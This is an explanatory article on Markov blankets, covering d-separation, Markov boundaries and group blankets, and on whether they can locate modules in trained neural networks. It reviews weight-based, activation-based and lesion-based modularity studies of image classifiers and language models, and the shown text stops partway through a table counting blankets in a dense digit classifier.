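# Markov blankets as a way to find modules in trained neural networks

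## What a Markov blanket is, and what a trained network is

A Markov blanket of a variable is a set of other variables that, once known, makes it statistically independent of everything else in the system, so the rest of the system provides no further information about it. The idea comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who worked in the 1980s on how a machine could reason with probabilities without using all its stored information at every step. Statisticians now use blankets to choose which measurements to give a predictor, and some neuroscientists use them to describe the boundary between an organism and its surroundings.

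The same idea might apply to trained neural networks. A trained network contains millions or billions of numbers that nobody set by hand, and anyone examining it has to decide where one part ends and another starts. A group of units with a small blanket seems like a natural candidate for a module, a part of the network that people can describe and test largely apart from the rest. Few researchers have published direct attempts to find modules this way, so much of the case for and against the approach rests on the older theory of blankets and on basic facts about how networks compute.

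### Independence, measured in bits

Two variables X and Y are independent when the probability of any pair of values is the product of the separate probabilities. Conditional independence is the same condition with a third variable, or set of variables, held fixed. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z when

P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) · P(y | z)

for all values x, y and z with P(z) > 0. Two thermometers in one room give readings that rise and fall together. For a person who already knows the true temperature, though, one reading is no help in guessing the other, provided that the instruments err separately.

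Mutual information puts a number on dependence:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) · log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of values, and the base-2 logarithm makes the unit the bit. If X is a fair coin toss and Y an exact copy of it, they share one bit. Conditional mutual information is the number of bits that X and Y share once Z is known:

I(X; Y | Z) = Σ P(x, y, z) · log₂ [ P(x, y | z) / (P(x | z) · P(y | z)) ]

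This quantity is never negative, and it equals zero exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given Z. *Markov Blanket and Markov Boundary of Multiple Variables* (Liu and Liu, 2018) uses this fact as a basic test. A positive value measures how far X and Y are from conditional independence given Z.

Learning Z can raise or lower the information X and Y share. If X is a fair coin flip and Y and Z are both copies of it, X and Y share one bit, but none once Z is known. If X and Y are instead independent fair coin flips and Z records whether they match, X and Y share nothing until Z is known. They then share one bit, because Z and either coin together determine the other coin.

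### Factorising a joint distribution

A complete probabilistic description of a system can be written as a table that gives a probability for every combination of its variables' values. Each added yes-or-no variable doubles the size of the table. Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, objected that such a table is too big to store and represents human reasoning poorly. People hesitate to judge the probability that many things are all true, but they can usually say easily whether one thing is relevant to another.

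A Bayesian network exploits that. It is a directed graph without cycles, with a node for each variable and a probability rule for each variable given its parents, the nodes that send arrows to it. The joint distribution is the product of those rules:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

Pearl's own example has become the standard one, and Russell and Norvig (2003), in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, tell it as follows. A house has a burglar alarm that also responds now and then to small earthquakes. Two neighbours, John and Mary, have promised to telephone the owner at work if they hear it. John sometimes mistakes the ringing of his telephone for the alarm; Mary likes loud music and sometimes misses it. Burglary and Earthquake each send an arrow to Alarm, and Alarm sends one to each caller, so that

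P(b, e, a, j, m) = P(b) · P(e) · P(a | b, e) · P(j | a) · P(m | a)

Five yes-or-no variables have 32 combinations, and since the probabilities must sum to one, a full table needs 31 numbers. The graph needs ten: one each for Burglary and Earthquake, four for Alarm (one per combination of its parents), and two for each caller. The chance that both neighbours call about an alarm that went off with no burglary and no earthquake is 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.998, or about 0.0006. The difference in size grows quickly as variables are added. For 30 yes-or-no variables with five parents each, Russell and Norvig count 960 numbers for the graph and more than a billion for the full table.

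The network is compact because some arrows are missing. For example, the missing arrow from Burglary to John encodes the assumption that John learns of burglaries only through the alarm.

### Chains, forks and colliders

Three variables in a row can meet at the middle one in three ways, and each has its own behaviour.

In a chain such as Burglary → Alarm → John, influence passes along the arrows. John's call is evidence of a burglary only through the alarm, so someone who already knows whether the alarm went off learns nothing more about the burglary from the call. A fork such as John ← Alarm → Mary has a common cause in the middle. The two calls tend to occur together, but once the state of the alarm is known, one call gives no further information about the other.

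A collider works the other way round. In Burglary → Alarm ← Earthquake, the outer variables are independent until someone learns whether the alarm is ringing, which makes them dependent. If the alarm is ringing and the radio then reports an earthquake, a burglary becomes much less likely, because the earthquake explains the alarm. Learning about a descendant of the collider has the same effect, but weaker. John's call is evidence that the alarm rang, so knowing about the call also makes burglary and earthquake dependent.

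D-separation is the rule for reading conditional independences off a whole graph. It applies these facts to every path between two nodes, where a path can follow arrows in either direction. A set Z blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle node is in Z. It also blocks a path that contains a collider if neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in Z. Z d-separates X and Y if it blocks every path between them.

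*d-Separation* (Geiger, Verma and Pearl, 2013), written in 1989 but put online much later, states that every d-separation in a graph implies a conditional independence in every distribution that factorises along the graph. Any independence that d-separation does not imply fails in at least one of these distributions, so no method that uses only the arrows could find more independences that hold in all of them. Checking for d-separation takes time proportional to the number of arrows.

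A distribution may contain independences that its graph does not imply, because of the particular values of its parameters. For example, if X raises Y along one path and lowers it by exactly the same amount along another, X and Y can be independent even though two paths join them. Faithfulness is the assumption that the graph implies every independence in the distribution.

### Why the blanket has three ingredients

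In a Bayesian network, a node's parents, children and children's other parents together form a Markov blanket. Pearl's 1986 paper contains this result under the name "screening neighborhood", and *Conditional Independence and Its Representations* (Pearl, Geiger and Verma, 1989) derives it from d-separation.

One can check this by following a path out of the node. If the path goes through a parent, that parent has an arrow into the node, so it cannot be a collider on the path, and knowing its value blocks the path. If the path goes down to a child and on to the child's own children, it forms a chain, and knowing the child's value blocks it. If the path goes down to a child and then up to another of the child's parents, the child is a collider, and knowing its value opens the path. The blanket must therefore include that other parent, which blocks the path again.

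For the alarm network the rule gives these blankets:

| Node | Parents | Children | Children's other parents | Blanket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | none | Alarm | Earthquake | Alarm, Earthquake |
| Earthquake | none | Alarm | Burglary | Alarm, Burglary |
| Alarm | Burglary, Earthquake | John, Mary | none | all four others |
| John | Alarm | none | none | Alarm |
| Mary | Alarm | none | none | Alarm |

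Earthquake belongs in Burglary's blanket although no arrow joins them. Suppose the probability of a burglary is 0.001 and that of an earthquake is 0.002, and the alarm sounds with the usual probabilities for this example: 0.95 after both events, 0.94 after a burglary alone, 0.29 after an earthquake alone and 0.001 after neither. When the alarm sounds, the probability of a burglary is about 37 per cent. If we also learn that there was an earthquake, that probability falls to about 0.3 per cent, so Alarm alone is not a blanket.

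Averaging can hide a strong dependence that appears only rarely. In the same example, Burglary and Earthquake share about 0.18 bits when the alarm sounds. But the alarm sounds in only about one in 400 cases, so the conditional mutual information, which averages over all cases, is less than a thousandth of a bit.

Pearl wanted blankets for local inference. If permission to ignore most of what one knows is to be safe, something has to say which part matters, and the blanket does so for one variable at a time. His method of stochastic simulation, in *Evidential reasoning using stochastic simulation of causal models* (1987), estimates probabilities by generating many random scenarios and counting how often an event occurs, and it needs only "purely local computations". The reason is visible in the formula for one variable given all the others:

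P(x | everything else) ∝ P(x | parents of x) × Π P(child | parents of that child)

The product runs over the children of x. Every other factor of the joint distribution lacks x and cancels. For Burglary, the right-hand side is P(b) · P(a | b, e), which includes Earthquake but neither caller. In this use, an expert has already specified the variables and arrows, and the blanket reduces the computation. Finding the parts of a system that has no such graph is a different task.

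### Blanket and boundary

The set of all other variables is always a Markov blanket for a variable, because nothing is left outside it, and adding variables to a blanket gives another blanket. Knowing that a variable has a blanket is therefore uninformative. It is more informative to find a Markov boundary, which is a blanket from which nothing can be removed without losing the independence. Usage varies, and *A survey on independence-based Markov networks learning* (Schlüter, 2011) uses "blanket" only for the minimal set.

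The three-ingredient rule always gives a blanket but not always a boundary, because its result depends on the graph, and one distribution can have many graphs. Russell and Norvig rebuild the alarm network by adding the variables in a deliberately bad order: Mary, John, Earthquake, Burglary, Alarm. The new graph represents the same distribution, but it has an arrow between every pair of nodes and needs all 31 numbers. In that graph, Burglary's blanket consists of all four other variables. John and Mary are still redundant given Alarm and Earthquake, but the graph doesn't show this. Pearl, like Russell and Norvig, recommends adding causes before their effects, which tends to give sparse graphs. If the distribution is faithful to the graph, the three ingredients are exactly the boundary.

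Whether a variable has only one boundary depends on the intersection property. It concerns two sets of variables, Y and W, each of which might be redundant in the presence of the other:

If X is independent of Y given Z and W, and X is independent of W given Z and Y, then X is independent of Y and W together given Z.

When this holds throughout a distribution, each variable has exactly one boundary. A strictly positive distribution, in which every combination of values has a probability above zero, guarantees this property. Positivity is sufficient but not necessary, although Schlüter treats it as both. Liu and Liu prove that the property fails because of interchangeable information, meaning that two sets of variables each bear on X and either one makes the other superfluous.

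### From one node to a group

A module would contain many units, so the definition has to cover groups, and it extends to them directly. For a group T within a set of variables V, a set M outside T is a Markov blanket of T if, given M, T is independent of the remaining variables in V (the "rest"). Equivalently, the conditional mutual information I(T; rest | M) is 0 bits.

Groups can have smaller blankets than their members. Burglary and Earthquake each need two variables in their blankets, but the pair {Burglary, Earthquake} needs only Alarm, because the dependence between the two causes is now inside the group and doesn't need to be screened off. The group {Alarm, John, Mary} needs only Burglary and Earthquake, whereas Alarm alone needs all four other variables. Blankets are attractive for finding parts because a well-chosen group contains its own interactions and has a small blanket.

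The obvious way to find a group's blanket is to combine its members' blankets and remove the members themselves. Liu and Liu illustrate this on the ALARM network, a medical monitoring model with 37 variables and 46 arrows that is unrelated to Pearl's burglar alarm example. Two neighbouring variables have blankets of seven and six variables, and the combined blanket for the pair has nine.

The recipe always works when the blankets are taken from the arrows. Geiger and colleagues describe an equivalent test for d-separation that shows why. It consists of joining any two parents of a common child, dropping the arrowheads, and looking for ordinary connections. In the resulting graph, a node's neighbours are its parents, its children and its children's other parents, which together make up its blanket. Any path out of a group must pass through a neighbour of one of its members.

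Pooling the members' blankets and then removing the members can fail when the blankets are minimal ones taken from the probabilities. Liu and Liu give an example with four variables, in which A sends arrows to B and C, and C sends one to D. They choose the probabilities so that A and B contain the same information about C. Then {B} is a boundary of A, and {A} is a boundary of B. Pooling these and removing the members leaves the empty set, even though the pair {A, B} depends on C. This happens because each variable screens the other off from the rest of the network, and the recipe removes both. Using the arrows gives the right answer, {C}, because C is a child of A whether or not B makes it redundant. Liu and Liu show that pooling is safe when no such interchangeable information involves the group.

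### What a trained network is

A neural network is a function built from many simple steps. Its units stand in layers, and each unit computes a number, its activation, from the activations of the layer before. In the plainest design a unit multiplies each incoming activation by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve; a common choice replaces negative sums with zero. For a whole layer,

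h(next) = f(W · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, W the table of weights, b the constants and f the curve. Training sets the weights. The network processes examples, an algorithm measures the error of its output and nudges every weight in the direction that reduces it, and the cycle repeats many times. After training the weights usually stay fixed.

Large language models use a design called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. That list begins the residual stream at the token's position, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer does two things to the stream r:

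r ← r + attention(r), then r ← r + MLP(r)

The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small feedforward network that processes each position separately. Attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes three vectors at each position, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions it can use, which in a text generator are that position and the earlier ones. It converts the match scores into weights that sum to one, then adds the weighted average of the values to the stream. How much one position affects another therefore depends on the text, even though the learned weights stay the same. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a probability for each possible next token.

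Even a small transformer is much larger than the alarm network. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, a residual stream of 768 numbers at each position, and 36,864 MLP neurons. An analyst can use single neurons as the variables, or use features, which are directions in activation space that each stand for one property of the input and often involve many neurons.

A single run of such a network can be drawn as a graph that, like a Bayesian network, has nodes and arrows but no cycles, because later layers depend only on earlier ones. The two differ in their probability rules. John's call is uncertain even when the state of the alarm is known, but a unit that computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) has a fixed value once x₁ and x₂ are known. Russell and Norvig call this a deterministic node. In a standard trained network, every unit after the input is deterministic, so the same input gives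 the same activations, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

The inputs are the only source of randomness in a trained network. If the inputs are texts drawn from some collection, each activation is a random variable whose distribution depends on the collection and the fixed weights. A chatbot's answers vary because the program draws a token from the final probabilities after each run and adds it to the next run's input. If designers add noise inside the network, we can treat that noise as another input.

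Whether activations are independent therefore depends on the set of inputs as well as the network. Two neurons may be independent when the network processes news articles but strongly dependent when it processes computer code. Many combinations of activations never occur for any input, so the distribution is not strictly positive and the guarantee of a unique Markov boundary does not apply.

Can Markov blankets mark out modules inside a trained network, and would the resulting partition help someone carry out an interpretability audit? Such an audit uses a model's internals as well as its outputs to check for unwanted behaviour or aims.

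## What counts as a module, and how modular trained networks are

Engineers call a system modular when they can examine a part by itself and replace it with another part that does the same job. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) argues that the layers of a neural network do not count as modules, because the neurons in a layer have no direct connections to each other and a layer rarely has a specific function that a person could name. Researchers have therefore looked for other groups of neurons, using measures based on weights, activations, influence on the output, or the effects of damage. Two measures can divide the same network quite differently, so a claim that a network is modular means little unless it specifies the measure.

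### Strong connections inside, weak ones outside

Network science treats a neural network as a graph in which each neuron is a node and each connection counts by the absolute value of its weight. A good module has heavy connections inside it and light ones to everything else. For a group X, let W(X, rest) be the total weight of the connections that leave X, and let vol(X) be the total weight of all connections at each of its neurons, added up neuron by neuron. The normalised cut of a division into k groups is

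n-cut(X₁, …, Xₖ) = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

Low values are good. The cut divided by k is roughly the share of connection weight that crosses from one group to another.

Newman's Q, which the physicists Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman introduced for social and biological networks, adds a comparison with chance:

Q = Σ (eᵢ − aᵢ²)

Here eᵢ is the fraction of all connection weight that lies inside group i, and aᵢ is the fraction of all connection ends, counted by weight, that belong to its members. If the ends paired up at random, a fraction aᵢ² of the weight would fall inside group i. Putting the whole network in one group gives Q = 0, and a higher Q indicates a more modular division.

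Suppose a network has four inputs and four outputs. Inputs 1 and 2 both connect to outputs 1 and 2, inputs 3 and 4 both connect to outputs 3 and 4, and one extra connection runs from input 2 to output 3. All nine connections have weight 1. If the network is split into these two groups, each half contains four of the nine connections and nine of the 18 connection ends. The normalised cut is then 1/9 + 1/9, or about 0.22, and Q is 2 × (4/9 − 1/4), or about 0.39, so the split scores well on both measures.

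Both scores also use only the weights. A large negative bias, the constant that a unit adds to its inputs, can keep outputs 1 and 2 at zero for every input. Half the network would then do nothing, but neither score would change. The scores can also change while the network still computes the same function. For example, if units replace negative sums with zero, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten has no effect on the network's output.

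### Similar responses, similar effects

Other measures start from what the units do. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, separate "upstream" similarity, which concerns how two units respond to inputs, from "downstream" similarity, which concerns how they affect the output. Their simplest upstream measure is the absolute covariance of two activations across a dataset:

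S(i, j) = | cov(hᵢ, hⱼ) |

One of their downstream measures uses the network's error L:

S(i, j) = | average over inputs of ∂²L / ∂hᵢ∂hⱼ |

This second derivative is large when the effect of one unit on the error depends on the activation of the other. Two other measures compare how sensitive the units are to small changes in the input, and how sensitive the output is to small changes in the units. Lange and colleagues use these similarities in place of weights and search for the grouping with the highest Q.

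Covariance doesn't measure whether the rest of the network uses the activations, and the downstream measures don't account for what makes a unit active. All of them compare units two at a time, so they can miss a dependence among three. For example, if two fair coins are flipped and a third variable records whether they match, any two of the three are independent, but together they determine the third. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such cases exist.

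Co-activation on a topic is a related idea. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, sort neurons and texts at the same time. Their method, ULCMOD, matches each group of neurons Uₖ with a group of texts Sₖ and looks for the arrangement that maximises

(mean activation of the neurons in each Uₖ on the texts in its Sₖ) × (harmonic mean of the block sizes |Uₖ| · |Sₖ|)

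The first factor alone would produce very small modules, so the second factor penalises them. A high score means that the neurons in a group are strongly active on the same texts. Like covariance, the score doesn't measure whether their activity affects the model's output.

### Separability under damage

Neuroscientists learn what a brain region does partly from patients with damage to it, and researchers can damage a network deliberately. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) defines the importance of a group of neurons as

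importance = accuracy of the intact network − accuracy with the group disabled

where disabling a group means setting all weights into and out of its neurons to zero. A second score, for coherence, uses the drop in accuracy for each class of image separately and takes the range of those drops. A group that matters only for recognising sevens would have a wide range. The experiments compare each cluster with random groups of neurons, since removing neurons at random can also do harm.

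Disabling several groups of neurons in turn and testing the network on several tasks gives a damage matrix, with a row for each group and a column for each task. Groups are separable if disabling each one mainly harms its own task. This measure comes closest to the practical meaning of a module, but it can miss a group whose work other neurons can take over, and it depends on the tasks tested and on how the experimenter disables the neurons. It also doesn't measure how much information the groups exchange while the network is intact.

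### What the blanket criterion adds

A Markov blanket only has to screen a group off from the remaining variables, so the definition doesn't restrict how variables inside the group relate to each other. In the burglar alarm network, John and Mary together have a one-variable blanket, Alarm, although no arrow joins them. If every arrow has weight 1, separating the two callers from the other three variables gives a modularity of Q = −0.125, which is worse than leaving the network undivided.

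The eight-unit example has the opposite problem. Its two halves score well on both weight-based measures, but the stray connection gives the first half a large blanket. The blanket includes output 3, which is a child of input 2, and inputs 3 and 4, which are the other parents of output 3. So, going by the arrows, three of the second half's four units are in the blanket, and they would be even if the stray connection had a weight of 0.001.

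The criterion also does not require a group to have a function that people can interpret. If a group that handles grammar and an unrelated group that handles dates both have small blankets, merging them gives a group with a fairly small blanket too. Every group has some blanket, so identifying modules requires a rule for how small the blanket must be for a group of a given size. The other measures need comparable choices, such as the number of groups or a cut-off for similarity.

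### How modular are small image classifiers?

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, the successor to *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) measured the normalised cut of image classifiers. Their basic network had four hidden layers of 256 neurons. They trained it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then pruned 90 per cent of the weights, because pressure to save connections may cause modularity in biology. An algorithm divided the neurons into 12 clusters with a low cut. For comparison, they shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered each copy. They also tested large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, with 100 shuffles each.

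| Network | Cut after training | Mean cut of shuffled copies | Share of weight crossing, trained | Share crossing, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 74% | 77% |
| Digits, pruned, with dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 70% | 77% |
| Digits, pruned, with L1 penalty | 10.06 | 2.72 | 84% | 23% |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 7.80 | 8.21 | 65% | 68% |
| Inception-V3 (photographs) | 2.91 | 2.94 | 24% | 24% |

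Five pruned digit networks were trained without dropout, which switches off random units at each training step, or an L1 penalty, which discourages large weights. All five had lower cuts than all 50 of their shuffled copies, so the effect is reliable. But it is small, since about three quarters of the connection weight still crosses between clusters. The 2020 paper called its networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Inception-V3's low cut comes mainly from its architecture, since shuffling the weights barely changes it. With an L1 penalty, the trained networks were much less clusterable than their shuffled copies. Small convolutional networks, which are often used for images, never had lower cuts than all their shuffled copies after pruning, and none of the digit networks did when Filan and colleagues divided them into two clusters instead of 12.

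Some experiments tested why clusters form. Networks that could not learn 60,000 random images with random labels ended up no more clusterable than copies with shuffled weights. With only 3,000 images, which the networks could memorise, all ten networks trained without dropout were more clusterable than every one of their shuffled copies. Clusters therefore seem to come from learning, not just from the training algorithm. However, random labels have no subtasks for a module to carry out, so clustered weights are weak evidence of separate functions. Pictures of two digits side by side gave better evidence. Networks that had to add the two digits, which invites separate processing of each half, stood out more from their shuffled copies than networks that saw two digits of the same class, although their cuts were not consistently lower.

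Lange and colleagues tested whether different measures find the same groups of units. They trained 270 digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 64 units, varying dropout and the penalties on weights, and kept the 249 that reached at least 80 per cent accuracy. The upstream measures mostly agreed with each other on how to group the units, as did the downstream measures, but the two families gave very different groups. Training reduced this disagreement only slightly. Much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, so that part cannot be evidence of learned structure.

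They had expected dropout to lower Q by spreading each function over many units, but it raised Q more than anything else they tried, because sets of units became near-copies of each other. Such copies look like a tight cluster, but they hold interchangeable information, which makes Markov boundaries ambiguous. A network can therefore have a high Q even when its Markov blankets are hard to identify.

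### Language models divided in advance

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, used "module" to mean a part of the model that its designers had already built in. Each module is a weight matrix in a model from the Llama 2 family, such as the one that computes the queries in an attention layer. They collected 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and had ChatGPT 3.5 list the cognitive skills that each question requires. For each set, they pruned the model and recorded how much of each matrix remained. They then multiplied the table of skills by the table of pruning results, which gave each skill a profile over the matrices. A standard algorithm grouped skills with similar profiles and matrices with similar skills.

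The groups of skills did not match the categories of cognitive science, such as memory or social cognition, but the groups of matrices did differ in their mix of skills. To test whether that mattered, Bhandari and colleagues fine-tuned only the matrices associated with the relevant skills. This changed the weights more than fine-tuning random matrices did, but gave no clear gain in accuracy, and fine-tuning everything worked best. This negative result is limited because the method cannot detect a boundary that runs through the middle of a matrix, and it gives similar profiles to two skills that the same questions require, regardless of how the network implements them.

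Yu and colleagues used ULCMOD to group individual neurons into 5, 10, 15 or 20 modules in three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The method assigns every neuron and every text to exactly one module, a restriction they adopted to simplify the problem. It starts from an ordinary clustering, moves one neuron at a time to whichever module most improves the score, then does the same for the texts, and repeats both steps until nothing moves.

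On the 7-billion-parameter model with ten modules, ULCMOD scored 25.2 on its own objective, against 16.9 for the best of five standard clustering methods. Yu and colleagues also reduced each text to ten numbers, the average activation of each module, and trained a simple classifier to predict the text's category. The classifier was right 77.5 per cent of the time with ULCMOD's modules and 75.9 per cent with those from the best standard method. The ULCMOD modules therefore carry information about topics, but a quite different grouping carries almost as much.

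Yu and colleagues chose the number of modules beforehand. When set to ten, their method would return ten modules for any table of activations, including one from an untrained network. One of their ten modules looks like "Algorithmic Programming", and it splits into several when the number is raised to twenty, including one for analysing and debugging code. They interpret this as a hierarchy of functions, which may be right, but their main experiments don't include lesions or a comparison with untrained models. Either could show whether one level of division is more real than another.

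### Neurons for kinds of reasoning

Two papers from August 2026 used damage tests on language models and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Han, Andreas and colleagues (*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, 2026) asked whether language models divide their work as the human brain does. Brain imaging suggests that partly separate networks of regions support language, formal reasoning, reasoning about other people and reasoning about physical objects. They assembled 46 tasks from these four domains and tested six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, all released in 2024 or early 2025.

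Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every MLP neuron, the researchers computed

attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

where the gradient measures how strongly the model's preference for the right answer depends on that neuron. They summed the scores over all the pairs in a task and kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. To compare two tasks, they divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either. This overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains.

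While the model worked on one task, they then replaced the activations of the top neurons for another task with the values those neurons would have had on the alternative version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when both tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not.

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
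|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The difference in damage was statistically significant for every domain except social reasoning.

Han and colleagues chose the four domains and assigned the tasks to them before looking at any model. To check whether the groups would appear without the labels, they ran a clustering algorithm on the overlaps alone and set it to produce four clusters. The clusters came close to matching the domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This is evidence that the grouping of tasks reflects something in the models, although the researchers chose the number of clusters. The method groups tasks and doesn't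 divide the network itself, because each task's set leaves out more than 99 per cent of the neurons and some neurons are in several sets.

The overlap figures also look different when converted to the share of neurons that two sets have in common. Two sets of equal size with an overlap of 12.9 per cent share about 23 per cent of their neurons, so even two tasks from the same domain mostly rely on different top neurons. With an overlap of 3.0 per cent, they share about 6 per cent. Two random sets of this size would share about 0.1 per cent, so the domains are far from independent in the neurons they use.

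Larger sets of neurons are less distinct across domains. With the top 5 per cent of neurons, the overlap within domains is 1.4 times the overlap between them. In Qwen2.5-32B, damaging sets of that size lowered scores by 43 points within domains and by almost 17 points in other domains. The size of the effect also depends on the kind of damage. Replacing activations with values from the alternative problem pushes the model towards a wrong answer. Substituting average activations instead reduced the drop in Qwen2.5-32B's formal reasoning scores from 32.9 points to 8.0, and in its physical reasoning scores from 14.9 to 1.8. The pattern across domains remained, but the models mostly still worked without these neurons.

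Shared wording is another possible explanation, since seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template. Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by text similarity alone and recovered the domains much less well, scoring 0.39 at best. Belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after they adjusted for text similarity, though the effect was much smaller under the strongest adjustment. They also point out that GPT-2 small shows only the division between language and everything else. This control is weaker because GPT-2 usually prefers the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem, which leaves little for the attribution scores to measure.

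### Neurons for languages, but not for subjects

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, looked at three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and compared two ways of dividing text. One was by academic subject: quantitative, biomedical, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. The other was by language or type of text: English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. For each neuron they computed its share of activity in each domain,

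share of neuron n in domain d = (mean absolute activation on d) / (sum of the same quantity over all four domains)

A neuron with no preference has a share of 25 per cent in every category. None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had a share above 60 per cent for any subject, and 99 per cent stayed below 39 per cent. For languages and code, between 0.65 and 1.14 per cent of neurons exceeded 60 per cent. A simple classifier could still identify the subject of a question from the activations more than 85 per cent of the time. The activations contained information about subjects, but it was spread over neurons shared by all the subjects.

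For the damage test, Armstrong and colleagues disabled the 2 per cent of neurons with the highest shares for a domain by setting them to zero, then subtracted the effect of disabling the same number of random neurons. Disabling a language's own neurons raised the model's prediction error on that language by an average of 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 nats per token in the three models (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The average effect on the other languages was close to zero. The largest increase was 8.58 nats, for Chinese in Mistral-7B, where the typical probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 5,000. Disabling the same neurons raised the error on English by 0.013 nats.

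Disabling a subject's set lowered accuracy by 12 to 18 points on that subject and by 3 to 8 points on the others. Armstrong and colleagues call this flat, but it does show some separation, though much less than for languages. The two results are hard to compare exactly because the subject result uses accuracy on multiple-choice questions and the language result uses prediction error on running text.

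As in the study by Han and colleagues, the researchers picked the domains. They also fixed the size of each set, so every domain would get one whether or not the network has a corresponding part. The paper mentions that the language sets barely overlap, but the same is true of the subject sets. Most pairs of subjects overlap less than random sets of the same size would. This follows from the selection rule, because a neuron's shares add up to one, so a high share for one domain leaves less for the others. Only the damage results distinguish languages from subjects.

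Even the separable sets do not quite match their labels. Disabling the code neurons lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems written in English by 16 to 24 points, more than disabling the English neurons did in any of the models. In Llama-3.2-3B, disabling the Chinese neurons also lowered it by 10 points. These figures come from 150 problems per model, so the smaller differences are uncertain, but the effect of the code neurons, which a test on code alone would have missed, appears in all three models.

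Armstrong and colleagues conclude that separable groups form only where the training data already fell into parts with different tokens, as Chinese and English text do. They did not test this by training models on different data, and the results of Han and colleagues count against the claim that different tokens are necessary, since the physical and social tasks are both in English. The difference in method may explain much of the conflict. Averaging activity over a whole question can miss a neuron that is active in all kinds of text but affects the answer only in some. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-based methods might find other neurons. Han and colleagues also used larger models, and their sets of neurons were a twentieth of the size as a share of the network.

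Neither paper tested for screening off, and measuring the damage from disabling neurons is no substitute for that test. Disabling the Chinese neurons in Mistral-7B harms almost nothing but its Chinese, but many other neurons probably also respond differently to Chinese text, so their activations would share information with those of the Chinese neurons. The group would have a small blanket only if a few activations accounted for all of that shared information.

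## The blanket read from the wiring of a dense network

The wiring of a trained network is fully known. A unit's Markov blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents, so an analyst could read every blanket from the wiring without running the network. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, define the graph this requires. Each node is an operation, and each arrow passes one operation's output to another. Since the graph has no cycles, it can serve as a Bayesian network. However, most trained networks are densely wired, which makes the blankets so large that they separate very little.

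### Nonlinear units, missing arrows

D-separation grew out of work with probability tables, but it also applies to units that compute curves and thresholds. According to Pearl's *The Mathematics of Causal Inference*, separation in the graph implies independence in the distribution, whatever functions the nodes compute, as long as the graph has no cycles and the outside influences on its variables are independent of one another. The independences implied by the graph still hold when units are deterministic, though there may be others that the graph doesn't show.

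In a nonlinear system with feedback, two variables can stay dependent even though d-separation implies that they are independent. *Directed Cyclic Graphical Representations of Feedback Models* describes an example. This problem doesn't arise in a feedforward network, which has no loops. A chatbot feeds its own tokens back into itself, but that process can be drawn as a longer graph without loops, with a new copy of the network for each token.

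The condition about outside influences needs more care, because neighbouring pixels in an image are far from independent. Adding an arrow between every pair of pixels solves this. In a fully connected network, these arrows don't change any blanket, because any two pixels already share all their children.

The main difficulty is that the network is dense. Pearl points out in *Causal inference in statistics* that an arrow only allows for an influence, which may be strong, weak or zero, and that only a missing arrow rules one out. For the same reason, Scutari and Strimmer (2010), in *Introduction to Graphical Modelling*, consider blankets useful for interpretation when a graph has few arrows for its number of nodes. The ALARM medical network has about 1.2 arrows per variable, while a small digit classifier can have more than a hundred per unit.

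### Counting blankets in a digit classifier

An example network has 784 inputs (one for each pixel of a small image), two hidden layers of 128 units each, and ten outputs, for a total of 1,050 units. Every unit has an arrow to every unit in the next layer, which makes 118,016 arrows.

A unit in the first hidden layer has 784 parents and 128 children. Each child's other parents are the remaining 127 units in the first hidden layer. The blanket therefore contains 784 + 128 + 127 = 1,039 of the 1,049 other units, and it screens the unit off only from the ten outputs.

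| Unit or group | What its blanket contains | Size | Units screened off |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 783 pixels, first hidden layer | 911 | 138 |
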